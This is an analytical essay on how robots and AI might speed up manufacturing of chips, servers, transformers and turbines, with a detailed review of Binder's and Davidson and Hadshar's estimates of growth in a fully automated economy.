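An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. The industry automated wafer handling about two decades ago because people shed dust, which ruins chips. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed pods of up to 25 wafers between machines, and a robot arm at each machine lifts the wafers out.

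Most of the remaining staff maintain machines or adjust the process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in 2024 that it would spend more than $65 billion on three plants in Arizona and employ about 6,000 people there. That is nearly $11 million per job. If the plants last ten years on average and each employee costs $150,000 a year, the plants cost $6.5 billion a year and the staff $0.9 billion. Replacing all the staff with free robots would cut the combined cost by 12%.

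Robots could still add output by keeping machines running. If etching is the slowest step and robots cut the etching machines' downtime from 10% to 8%, the plant makes about 2% more wafers. In December 2024, the American equipment maker Lam Research launched Dextro, a specialised robot that helps technicians maintain etching machines. A technician wheels it to a machine, where it does precise jobs such as tightening the bolts on a vacuum seal.

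Samsung's reported target of running its chip plants almost without people by 2030 mainly concerns this remaining work. Its plants already moved wafers automatically when Korean media reported the target around the start of 2024. According to those reports, Samsung was developing its own sensors to monitor conditions inside machines, such as the plasma that etches the wafer. Software could then make adjustments that engineers make today. Reaching the target would raise output only if the machines broke down less often or produced more good chips.

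### Lithography machines, construction and yield

The finest layers of a chip need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. It sold 44 in 2024, and chipmakers have roughly 300. If ASML sells 50 a year, that stock will take about six years to double, even if no machine is retired. To double it in one year, ASML would have to deliver six times as many. Newer machines expose more wafers an hour, so capacity grows somewhat faster than the number of machines.

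ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines need mirrors that the German company Zeiss polishes to within a fraction of a nanometre, and a light source that fires a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second. Very few firms can make such parts, and expanding their output means building more polishing and measuring equipment. Adding labour on ASML's assembly floor wouldn't remove this constraint.

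A new chip plant also takes years to open. TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. In 2023 it blamed a delay on a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. A robot that can carry totes is still far from able to do that work, which includes connecting machines to toxic gas lines.

Even a finished plant may produce few good chips. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model assumes that defects land at random:

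yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 20% of the chips have no defect, and at 0.1 the figure is 45%. Halving the defect rate therefore more than doubles the output of perfect chips from the same machines. (Chipmakers also sell chips with a few faulty circuits switched off, so the real gain is smaller.)

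Engineers find the sources of defects by trial and error over months or years, and a competitor can't buy that knowledge along with the machines. Samsung buys lithography machines from the same supplier as TSMC, and it started producing 3-nanometre chips in June 2022, about six months before TSMC did. Most of the big customers still went to TSMC, and press reports attribute this largely to Samsung's low yields.

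### Foxconn's humanoids in Houston

Once a plant has made the chips, other factories mount them on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. Wistron, a Taiwanese company, began mass production of boards for Nvidia's GB300 system in Fort Worth, Texas, in July 2026. The plant cost nearly $700 million, according to *Wistron launches first US-made Nvidia GB300 compute baseboard* (Lee, 2026). Workers then fit the boards into trays with their power and cooling connections, and slide the trays into a rack. A GB300 rack holds more than 30 trays with hundreds of connectors. Instrumental, which sells inspection software to manufacturers, calls the assembly largely manual.

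Foxconn builds more than 40% of the world's AI servers. In October 2025 it announced that it would put humanoid robots running Nvidia's GR00T model on the production lines of its Houston plant. The companies had been aiming to deploy them in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025).

By March, the plan had slipped slightly. Wei-Jiun Lee, a Foxconn robotics engineer, said that "fewer than 10" humanoids would start on a GB300 line in mid-April (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026, *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*). At a trade show, Foxconn's robots moved parts, fastened screws and handled materials. They have wheels and fixed grippers, and Foxconn plans to swap the grippers depending on the task. Lee had no timeline for harder jobs.

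At the end of October, the chairman of Foxconn's server subsidiary told Reuters that more than ten humanoids were deployed at the Texas facilities "for internal use" (Business Standard's *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026)). He didn't say which tasks they do, how fast they work or how often people step in. Nvidia describes wheeled humanoids in Foxconn's factories picking and placing parts and fastening screws, but doesn't give rates either.

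Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston, so ten robots would be fewer than two per building. If they work at 40% of a person's speed, as ZhaoFeng's robots do, ten would do the work of four people on each shift, which is too few to affect how many servers Foxconn ships.

The robots in Houston may not all be humanoids. According to The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*, Skild AI announced in March that its model would control robots on the server-rack assembly lines there, and it also signed partnerships to put the model into ordinary industrial arms. Foxconn seems to be hedging between humanoids and other robots. At its annual technology show in October, it introduced two more wheeled humanoids, one that lifts things and one that bends at the waist to assemble and load. But Liao (2026), in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot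 hype*, writes that robots got less coverage at the show than a year earlier and that Foxconn emphasised industrial and medical machines over two-legged ones.

### Busbars and cables

Better figures exist for robots that Nvidia and Foxconn built for specific jobs on GB300 test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its systems before they ship to customers. The robots do two of the fiddliest steps. They pick up a busbar, a metal bar that carries power across the tray, put it in place and screw it down at 16 points. They also plug in four connectors that have cables attached. ServerNews' *Машины, которые делают машины* (2026) gives Nvidia's test results:

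| | Result | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Busbar, success rate | above 95% | 99.5% |
| Busbar, time | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Connectors, success rate | 90–95% | unpublished |
| Four connectors, time | about 160 seconds (calculated) | 72 seconds |

If the connector success rate covers all four cables together, between 86 and 90% of trays are correct after both steps. If it is for each cable, 62 to 77% are. Either way, a person would have to correct at least one tray in ten. Nvidia says the technology isn't ready for large-scale use, partly because the robot's two arms don't yet coordinate well when plugging in connectors.

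Other outlets reported the same results as a production-line success. World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* credits the robots with a big improvement in yield and reports a cycle time no more than twice a skilled worker's, which would be an output ratio of at least 0.5. But the article lists that figure next to two time targets that the robots missed, so it may also be a target. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) also reports improved success rates (Hon Hai is Foxconn's formal name). The improvement is probably over earlier attempts at automation rather than over human workers, since a server factory could not accept workers who got one busbar in 20 wrong.

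Work on test trays suits a flexible robot better than most factory jobs do. Nvidia changes its designs quickly and needs relatively few of these trays, so a fixed line would be out of date before it paid for itself. Even so, the engineers had to develop 3D-printed gripper fingers, add force sensors and train a vision model to find small connectors among reflective parts. *PAKT* (2026), a research project on robots that learn assembly by practising, uses a similar pair of jobs from an unnamed electronics production line. The robot presses a fixture into a tray and then inserts a busbar, with very little clearance.

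Removing a difficult step is cheaper than automating it. In October, Foxconn (2026) showed a server tray with no cables, hoses or fans inside. World Journal reports that Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys assembled racks of Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, on a "100% automated" line and shipped them to Microsoft, but it doesn't specify which steps that figure covers. If the claim is roughly right, I suspect the designers deserve most of the credit, because a robot can slide in a tray much more easily than it can plug in a loose cable.

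Software may also cut the cost of teaching robots such jobs. Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley had AI coding agents train robots on real hardware, and the robots reached 99% success at tasks such as installing a graphics card, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's AI agents taught robots to install GPUs into motherboards*. At Longcheer, engineers had to train the robots for every new task. The agents' results so far come from a laboratory, but if agents could do that work reliably in a factory, automating small batches would become much more attractive.

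### What server factories are short of

According to Udinmwen's *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (2026), Foxconn's manufacturing is fully booked through 2028. Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World's A.I. Servers* (2026) reports that Dell took $60.2 billion of AI orders in one quarter of 2026 and had a backlog of $132.3 billion. Demand is well ahead of supply, but the constraint may not be assembly workers.

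Dell can build, test and ship a rack, retest it at the customer's site and hand it over within 24 hours, according to NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories*. This is a supplier's claim about a favourable case, but if it is even roughly typical, a customer who waits months for a rack is mostly waiting for chips, other parts, factory space or a place in the queue.

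Wages are also a tiny part of a rack's cost. Suppose a rack sells for $3 million and takes 200 hours of assembly at $30 an hour. The labour costs $6,000, or 0.2% of the price. If financing costs 10% a year, tying up $3 million for two weeks costs about $11,500, nearly twice the labour cost. In the first nine months of 2026, Foxconn spent about $4.9 billion on plant and equipment. Its operations used another $3.8 billion of cash, even though profits rose, because so much money was tied up in supplying customers.

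Robots and software are worth more to server factories for preventing delays and mistakes than for saving wages. Instrumental says its inspection software shortens final system builds by up to 14 days. At Foxconn, workers still assemble Nvidia's GB300 boards, but AI checks that they follow the procedure. Nvidia says this raised the share of boards that pass their first test by 3%.

If chip supply grew much faster than server factories could hire, labour could become the limit on server output, and a robot that ran a night shift would then add to it. Much of the handwork is outside the server factory, because a single data centre can need 27,000 miles of network cable to be installed. The racks are also of little use until the building has power.

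### Winding a transformer

A transformer changes the voltage of an electric current, and every large power plant and data centre needs several. A large one can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and makers usually design it for a particular customer. The main steps are:

1. Machines cut thin sheets of special silicon steel, and workers or robots stack them into a core.
2. Workers wind insulated copper conductor around a large cylinder to make the coils.
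3. A crew lowers the coils over the core and connects them.
4. An oven dries the assembly for days, because moisture weakens the paper insulation.
5. The crew seals everything in a steel tank, fills it with oil and tests it at voltages higher than it will meet in normal use.

Winding the coils of large transformers is the most obvious job for a better robot. A motor turns the cylinder that the coil is wound on, but a person guides the stiff conductor, keeps the turns tight, places spacers that leave gaps for oil to flow, and bends the conductor where it crosses to the next layer. A large coil can take weeks. Machines already wind the small transformers that hang on utility poles, because makers build thousands of them to the same design.

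The best recent evidence on robots doing comparable work comes from electric motors, which are far smaller. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots that insert and solder motor cables on a real production line. They finished 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes, or 172 seconds per motor including safety pauses. Without the pauses, a robot cycle took 159 seconds, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. With them, the robots produced motors at 82% of the experienced worker's rate. The robots' pace was steadier, since people sometimes need more than three minutes to correct a mistake.

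Two of the 324 soldering operations failed, a success rate of 99.4%. That is good enough for motors, where a failure means losing one cheap unit or spending a few minutes on rework. But if a robot had to make 100 joints or crossovers in one large transformer with the same success rate, only 55% of transformers would be free of faults. A fault in an inner layer might not appear until the final voltage test, and the crew would then have to take the transformer apart.

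The German machine builder Georg already sells lines on which robots stack the core sheets as they come off the cutter. This saves labour on a repetitive step but leaves most of the winding to people.

Transformer factories are much more labour-intensive than chip plants. In 2025 Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million factory for large transformers in Virginia, which is due to open in 2028 and employ 825 people. That is about $550,000 of investment per job, a twentieth of the figure for TSMC in Arizona. A robot that could do the work would therefore matter more in transformer factories than in chip plants.

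Large transformers, like labour, are in short supply. American buyers in 2025 waited about two and a half years for one. Building a transformer takes months, so most of the wait is for production to start. Few mills make the silicon steel, and every transformer needs time in a drying oven and a test bay. Makers have also been slow to add factories because they remember earlier booms that ended.

Even with faster winding, a transformer factory would take time to clear its backlog. If a factory builds 100 transformers a year, receives 100 new orders a year and has 200 waiting, the wait is two years. If robots raise its output by 20%, the wait falls to 20 months at once. After three years it is down to 14 months, provided that orders don't rise and no other step limits output.

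### Casting turbine blades

The queue for gas turbines is even longer. At the end of 2025 the American maker GE Vernova had orders and reserved production slots for about 80 gigawatts, or about four years of output at the rate it planned to reach during 2026, about 20 gigawatts a year. Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the other two big makers, also have long order books.

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives the hot gas through rows of blades that turn a shaft. Manufacturers machine the shaft and discs from huge steel and nickel forgings, attach hundreds of blades, balance the rotor and close the casing around it. The hardest parts to get are the blades closest to the flame, which work in gas hotter than the melting point of the metal they are made of.

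To make such a blade, a foundry moulds a wax copy, coats it with layers of ceramic and melts out the wax. It then pours in a nickel alloy and cools the metal very slowly from one end, often so that the whole blade forms a single crystal. Machines drill cooling holes and spray on a protective coating. Robots already dip the wax copies in ceramic slurry at many foundries, while people assemble the wax parts and do much of the finishing and inspection.

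A general-purpose robot could help with those jobs, but it wouldn't make the metal cool faster. Raising output takes more furnaces, more forging presses and a high share of good castings. Only a few foundries can make the largest blades, and jet engine makers want their capacity too. GE Vernova has mostly expanded by adding machine tools and workers to existing plants, which is quicker than building new ones.

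Developers can avoid the turbine queue by building solar farms, where robots like Maximo can already help. But solar farms need transformers too.

### Could chips hold back the first doublings?

Chips, transformers and turbines all have long lead times, but most of the argument about fast industrial growth has been about chips. Binder's first essay on an automated economy calculates how fast it could grow once robots and AI do all the work. One reader commented that the main obstacle to doubling everything else would probably be doubling the output of cutting-edge chips, which could be hard to do every year with today's technology. The reader doubted that more spending could make up for the sector's great complexity and long lead times, but still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely.

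Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the physical capital to be the limit, even with pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If chip plants take longer to build, the economy can compensate by building more of them at once.

If the economy doubles every year and a chip plant takes three years to build, plants started today will open in an economy eight times as large, so builders must start eight times as many plants as are opening now. Because spending is spread over the three years, the average dollar is tied up for about a year and a half, during which the economy grows 2.8-fold. The delay therefore makes a chip plant cost about 2.8 times as much in terms of lost growth. If chip plants were 2% of all capital, they would in effect become about 5.5%. This added cost matters, but it wouldn't stop the economy from growing fast.

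This reasoning applies to an economy that has already been growing fast for years. At the start of the boom, nobody will have begun building eight times as many plants three years earlier. In his first essay, Binder considers how fast an economy could grow if its factories were already the right mix, not how fast today's economy could get there. He also says he hasn't studied chips in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector in his data.

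How much the slow start matters depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes that one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. This relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. The table shows how many chips it would take to replace 160 million workers, roughly the American workforce, if Binder's figure is right or too low. It assumes 50 good chips per wafer and a very large plant that makes 100,000 wafers a month.

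| Computing per worker | AI chips needed | Wafers needed | Time for one very large plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binder's estimate | 10 million | 200,000 | 2 months |
| 10 times as much | 100 million | 2 million | 20 months |
| 100 times as much | 1 billion | 20 million | 16 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 10 billion | 200 million | 160 years |

These times are too short because they leave out the wafers needed for memory chips. In the first row, existing plants could make enough chips with a small part of their output. In the third row, several very large plants would have to make nothing else for years, and the supply of ASML's machines would limit how quickly new plants could be added. Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth a lot, but he expects the cost to keep falling.

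I think chips needn't limit growth in the long run, as Binder argues, but they could in the first few years, as the reader worries. The reader also suggested that the bottleneck might appear only after about the fourth doubling. That fits the table's second row, since chipmakers could at first divert wafers from phones and laptops. They would need many new plants only later, after they had had several years to build them.

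This problem applies mostly to the most advanced chips. The chips that control a robot's motors come from older kinds of plant, which don't need ASML's scarcest machines and are easier to copy. A shortage of advanced chips would therefore limit the number of robots with capable "brains" before it limited the number of robot bodies.

Long order books for servers show that the industry can't keep up with even today's demand for AI, well before any boom in robots. But limits on cash, construction or power could cause this backlog as easily as a shortage of chips. Advanced chips are probably still the hardest of these to speed up, because chip plants have almost no manual work for robots to take over. Transformer factories do have such work, and a robot that could wind coils reliably would directly shorten the wait for transformers, which data centres and robot factories both need.

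## How fast could a fully automated industry grow? The calculations

The shortages of chips, transformers and turbines come from a few industries that are slow to expand. How much one slow industry holds back the others depends on how much equipment it needs and how much the others buy from it. Binder has worked this out for the whole American economy, assuming that robots and AI do all the work. He finds a doubling time of about a year, which lengthens once he allows for construction delays and consumption.

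Calculations like this assume full automation, so they aren't evidence that it is near. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder had shown that very fast growth is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first of his four essays, Binder says that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

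### An economy with two goods

Imagine an economy that makes only machines and power. All the machines are identical, robots included, and each can work in a factory or in a power plant. The technology is simple:

- Making one machine a year takes one machine as equipment and 0.2 units of power.
- Supplying one unit of power a year takes three machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

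Nobody consumes anything, so all output goes back into production. Suppose the economy starts with 160 machines:

1. It puts 100 machines in factories, which make 100 new machines a year.
2. The factories need 20 units of power, so the other 60 machines go into power plants.
3. Sixteen of the 160 machines wear out each year, and 16 of the new ones replace them.
4. The remaining 84 new machines are a net gain of 52.5%.

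If the economy divides the new machines between factories and power plants in the same proportion, it can keep growing at this rate. Any other division is slower in the long run, because factories without power stand idle and so do power plants without customers. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest steady rate for any number of goods, and here the formula is short:

growth rate = 1 / (1 + 0.2 × 3) − 0.1 = 1/1.6 − 0.1 = 0.525 a year

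The 1.6 is the number of machines that the economy needs, in factories and power plants together, to make one machine a year. Dividing 0.69 by 0.525 gives a doubling time of 1.3 years. (These are continuous rates, like interest that compounds all the time. New machines start making others at once, so the economy is about 69% bigger after a year.)

If power plants cost twice as much, a unit of power takes six machines instead of three. The growth rate falls to 1/2.2 − 0.1, or 0.35 a year, and the doubling time rises to two years. Growth falls by only a third because the factories need as many machines as before. Binder's view that chips won't limit growth for long relies on the same reasoning.

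### From two goods to 398 industries

Input-output tables provide the same kind of information about real industries. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The latest full set covers 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, his 1945 projection of how much steel America would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

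Binder uses tables for 398 industries, along with government data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out. In a steadily growing economy with no consumption or trade, the output of every good has three uses:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment

In matrix form this is x = Ax + Dx + gBx. The list x holds the output of each industry, A holds what each industry buys per dollar of output, D holds the equipment it must replace each year, and B holds all the equipment it needs. A computer finds the growth rate g and the mix of industries x that satisfy every line at once. In the two-good economy, the line for machines is:

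machines made = (0.1 + g) × (machines made + 3 × power made)

Since power made is 0.2 times machines made, this gives the same 0.525.

Binder then adds two industries to replace workers. One makes robots at $30,000 each, and each robot works nearly nonstop in place of about four full-time workers. The other runs data centres, which cost $425,000 for each server with eight AI chips, including the building and its power supply. The table gives his growth rates per year:

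| How hard equipment works | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the year, no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At the expected cost, the economy doubles every 1.2 years if equipment is used as it is now, and in a little under 11 months if equipment runs round the clock. Binder thinks a robot economy would probably fall between the last two rows, because some equipment must always stop for cooling or repairs. Running machines harder may also wear them out faster, which would lower the growth rate in the middle row by about 2.5 percentage points.

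In Binder's own table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth by about 40% and lengthens the doubling time at current use from 1.2 years to 2.1. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but the table doesn't quite support his claim, in a later article for a general audience, that such an increase wouldn't affect growth significantly.

Today's robots may be worse than Binder's pessimistic case. The slower robot in the earlier payback example costs $150,000 and does 32 hours of human work a week, so replacing one full-time worker takes about $187,500 of robots. Binder's robot does it for $7,500, a twenty-fifth as much. If robots and computing both cost 25 times as much as he expects, extending the trend in his table gives growth of very roughly 0.2 a year, or a doubling in three to four years. Price alone therefore wouldn't prevent fast growth. Whether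 robots can do all the work without people matters much more.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1% and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would be only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Most of the growth would come from ordinary heavy industry operated by robots.

Binder found similar growth rates for other rich countries. He couldn't find reliable Chinese data, but he expects China's rate to be somewhat higher because its production uses more labour and less equipment.

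### Scarce materials, construction delays and consumption

Binder's calculation so far treats ore and oil as no harder to extract as the economy grows, new factories as ready immediately, and people as consuming nothing. *The AI Industrial Explosion* relaxes these assumptions one after another. Each row keeps the changes above it, and the doubling time is in brackets:

| Change | Equipment used as now | Round the clock |
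| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Mines and wells need twice the capital | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| New capital takes time to install | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

Metals have little effect on growth. The copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper, and each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining capital. But mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc uses so little of the economy's equipment that even if it needed twenty times as much, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical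 uses, though motors would be about 1.3 times as large. Below about 0.1% copper, however, the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and freeing it takes at least a hundred times as much energy.

Oil is a bigger constraint. Building enough equipment for an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining reserves, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. When Binder replaces fossil fuels with solar panels and four-hour batteries at projected 2030 prices, the round-the-clock growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, or to 0.50 with nuclear power.

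Both rates are well below the 0.70 in the table, which Binder presents as already accounting for the switch to renewable energy. An economy that gave up fossil fuels entirely would therefore grow more slowly than the table's last rows suggest. A reader also objected that four hours of battery storage is far too little for reliable solar power. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

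Construction delays also slow growth. If every new machine in the two-good economy took half a year to start work, the growth rate would fall from 0.525 to about 0.41. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders spend money gradually, so a six-month average delay corresponds to a factory that takes about a year to build. With a two-year average delay for buildings, his round-the-clock rate of 0.79 would fall to 0.49.

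Consumption has the largest effect in the table. When Binder models it with a standard economic formula for how people trade consumption now against more consumption later, growth falls by nearly half. He warns that no one knows how people would save in such an economy. If people in the two-good economy consumed half of its net output, it would grow at a rate of 0.26 a year and double every 2.6 years.

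One reader doubted that people would want so many goods, asking, "Who is buying a car every other day?" Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Ordinary consumer demand could therefore absorb a little over three doublings. Further growth would require demand for things people can't afford now, such as custom-built mansions, or another motive for producing more.

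Binder's main candidate for a reason to keep reinvesting is rivalry between countries. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first has about 2.2 times the output of the second, and it could turn that output into weapons. Governments that fear each other might therefore keep reinvesting long after their citizens had all the goods they wanted. This is plausible, but it means that very fast growth after the first few doublings would depend on politics as much as on production.

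### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has far too few machine makers to grow at these rates, and changing the mix of industries takes years.

The two-good example shows why. Suppose only 20 of the 160 machines make machines, with 12 more to power them. The other 128 make consumer goods or power the factories that do, and people don't want to consume any less. The economy makes 20 new machines a year, but 16 of them replace worn-out ones, so it starts out growing only 2.5% a year.

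If the four extra machines go into machine-making and its power plants, they produce more machines the next year, and the surplus builds up. The total number of machines doubles after 5.9 years. The second doubling takes only two years, and the third takes 1.6.

Binder's second essay does the same calculation for 71 industries, keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and basic metals can double within months, because today's output is tiny compared with what fast growth needs. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries, since it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. He uses the output of utilities, mostly electricity, as the best single measure of the size of the economy:

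| Electricity output compared with today | Equipment used as now | Round the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Tearing down existing buildings and reusing the parts would save a few months at most. Most of the buildings are homes or produce things people still need.

Delays before new buildings and equipment become useful lengthen these times. If buildings take half a year and equipment about five weeks, the first doubling with round-the-clock operation takes about four years instead of 2.4. With a half-year delay for everything and half of all output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% of output invested, the first doubling takes just under seven years.

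In Binder's calculation, an economy running round the clock has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. He finds this broadly consistent with Epoch AI's production estimates, though he allows for an initial wait while the first robot factories open.

These times start from the day robots and AI can do every job. Investors might take a while to respond, and the first automated construction projects would probably go slowly. But companies may already have built many more robots and machine tools by then, which would shorten the transition.

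A common objection to forecasts like this is that adoption is slow. Many factories have barely started using the robots that already exist, and Komatsu needed 18 years to put 1,000 driverless haul trucks to work. Binder replies that slow adoption would delay fast growth but not stop it. He adds that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a delay of a few years hardly matters.

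He also calculates how the timing depends on how many investors take part. If they put 13% of the country's output into a separate, fully automated sector each year, that sector would match the rest of the economy in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would take about twelve. Investing less than a hundredth as much adds only seven years because the sector reinvests everything it makes.

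The calculation is less convincing for the smaller investment, since it assumes that even a tiny automated sector can grow at full speed. In the United States, 0.1% of output is about $30 billion a year, less than half of what TSMC said it would spend on its three Arizona chip plants. A sector that small would have to buy chips, gearboxes and transformers from ordinary suppliers, so it couldn't grow faster than they do for long.

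Governments might also restrict the robots. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not prevent it, because a state or country that bans robots would fall behind those that allow them. He argues that even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology.

His argument is stronger for robots than for the chips that control them. Many countries could make motors and frames, but the most advanced chips depend on ASML's machines, so a few governments could still deny those chips to everyone else. How long they could do so would depend on how quickly other countries learned to make advanced chips or manage with older ones.

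### Older factories and cheaper power

In his first two essays, Binder assumes that every industry keeps its present methods and replaces workers with robots. In his third, he argues that this assumption underestimates growth, because today's factories are designed to economise on expensive human labour. If robot labour cost about 8% of a worker's wage, it would make sense to use more of it and less equipment.

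Industry used more workers and less machinery in the past, when wages were lower. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that had 50 workers with a 2017 mill that has five workers and far more machinery per ton of steel. If labour were free, the older mill would be better for fast growth, because the economy would have to build less equipment to make more steel. In the two-good economy, a method that needed 0.7 machines instead of one to make a machine a year would raise growth from 0.525 to 0.67.

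He finds that the American economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. He also considers other changes. Robots don't need offices, payroll departments or cabs for drivers. Average factories could copy the best ones. Equipment that lasts 30 years would be a waste in an economy that doubles every year, so firms could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner.

The table gives some of his results. All of them assume that factories run round the clock and that companies build as fast as anyone has so far.

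| Change in methods | Growth a year | Doubling time (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No offices or other equipment for human staff | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, cheaper equipment and more robot labour | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| No offices, and the best methods since 1947 for the easiest goods to compare | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Best methods since 1947 for more goods, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 months |

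Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He calls the essay "a grab bag of different effects" and is most confident about the offices. The estimates from old methods are weaker, because a machine tool from 1947 and one from 2017 aren't really the same product. He could compare only 97 of the 398 industries with older tables.

The fastest rates also depend on very short delays. Binder removes all permitting time, and he counts the time it takes to build a transformer or turbine but not the time a customer waits for a factory slot. Leaving out that wait is reasonable for an economy that has been growing steadily, since suppliers would have expanded to meet demand, but queues would slow the first few years.

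Since power is the slowest important industry, Binder's fourth essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, is about how much faster energy supply could grow with better technology. The energy payback time is how long a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that relied on such panels couldn't grow faster than 10% a day.

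An economy running on today's solar panels would need about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build its power system, including the supply chain. Binder designs a much lighter system with thin panels that last one year instead of 25. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, it would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After he adds the factories that make it and the time to ship parts, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month.

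These figures are upper limits for one industry, and the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes in large volumes. With present methods, even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Binder also says that robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up and to estimate than energy.

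### From AI managers to robot factories to nanotechnology

Binder starts from full automation. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe how an economy might reach it and what could follow. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work, because recordings of physical tasks are scarcer and real workplaces are messier.

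In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and receive instructions while working, and AI plans the work of the whole factory. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, multiplying a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move to manual jobs.

The tenfold estimate looks high, partly because it assumes every firm becomes as productive as the best ones, which Davidson and Hadshar put at about three times the average. Binder's third essay uses government data in which the best tenth of American plants produce about 50% more than average from the same inputs, and he thinks better management, research, computing and training could close only about a third of the gap between the best and worst plants. The two comparisons may measure productivity differently,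 but they are far apart for estimates of a single factor. The tenfold estimate also looks high because more workers need more machines.

In the next stage, robots replace the human workers and factories run without people. Davidson and Hadshar expect a network of factories to make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and more factories, rather than any single robot copying itself. They estimate in two ways how fast such a network could double.

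The simpler calculation compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (both figures are mistakenly in billions in the note). If all that value went into new capital, the capital would double in about two years. This ignores wages, which Davidson and Hadshar think matter less than the gain from running factories day and night. They then assume that AI could also make the factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to about a year or less.

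Their other estimate starts with a robot's pay:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot that works day and night, as well as the best people, might do six times as much, worth $240,000.
3. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for a copy of itself in five months.
4. But doubling in five months would mean building new factories in weeks. The makers would also have to recover the cost of each factory in months instead of ten years or so.
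5. These problems become manageable at a doubling time of one to two years.
6. AI could also do the engineering and management that people now do, which might halve the cost of robots and bring the doubling time back to a year or less.

Both methods agree with Binder's result of about a year, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Binder assumes no gain in productivity, while Davidson and Hadshar need a large one to shorten the doubling time from two years to one. They also credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method that uses factory values. They conclude that the initial doubling time in the real world is likely to be "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

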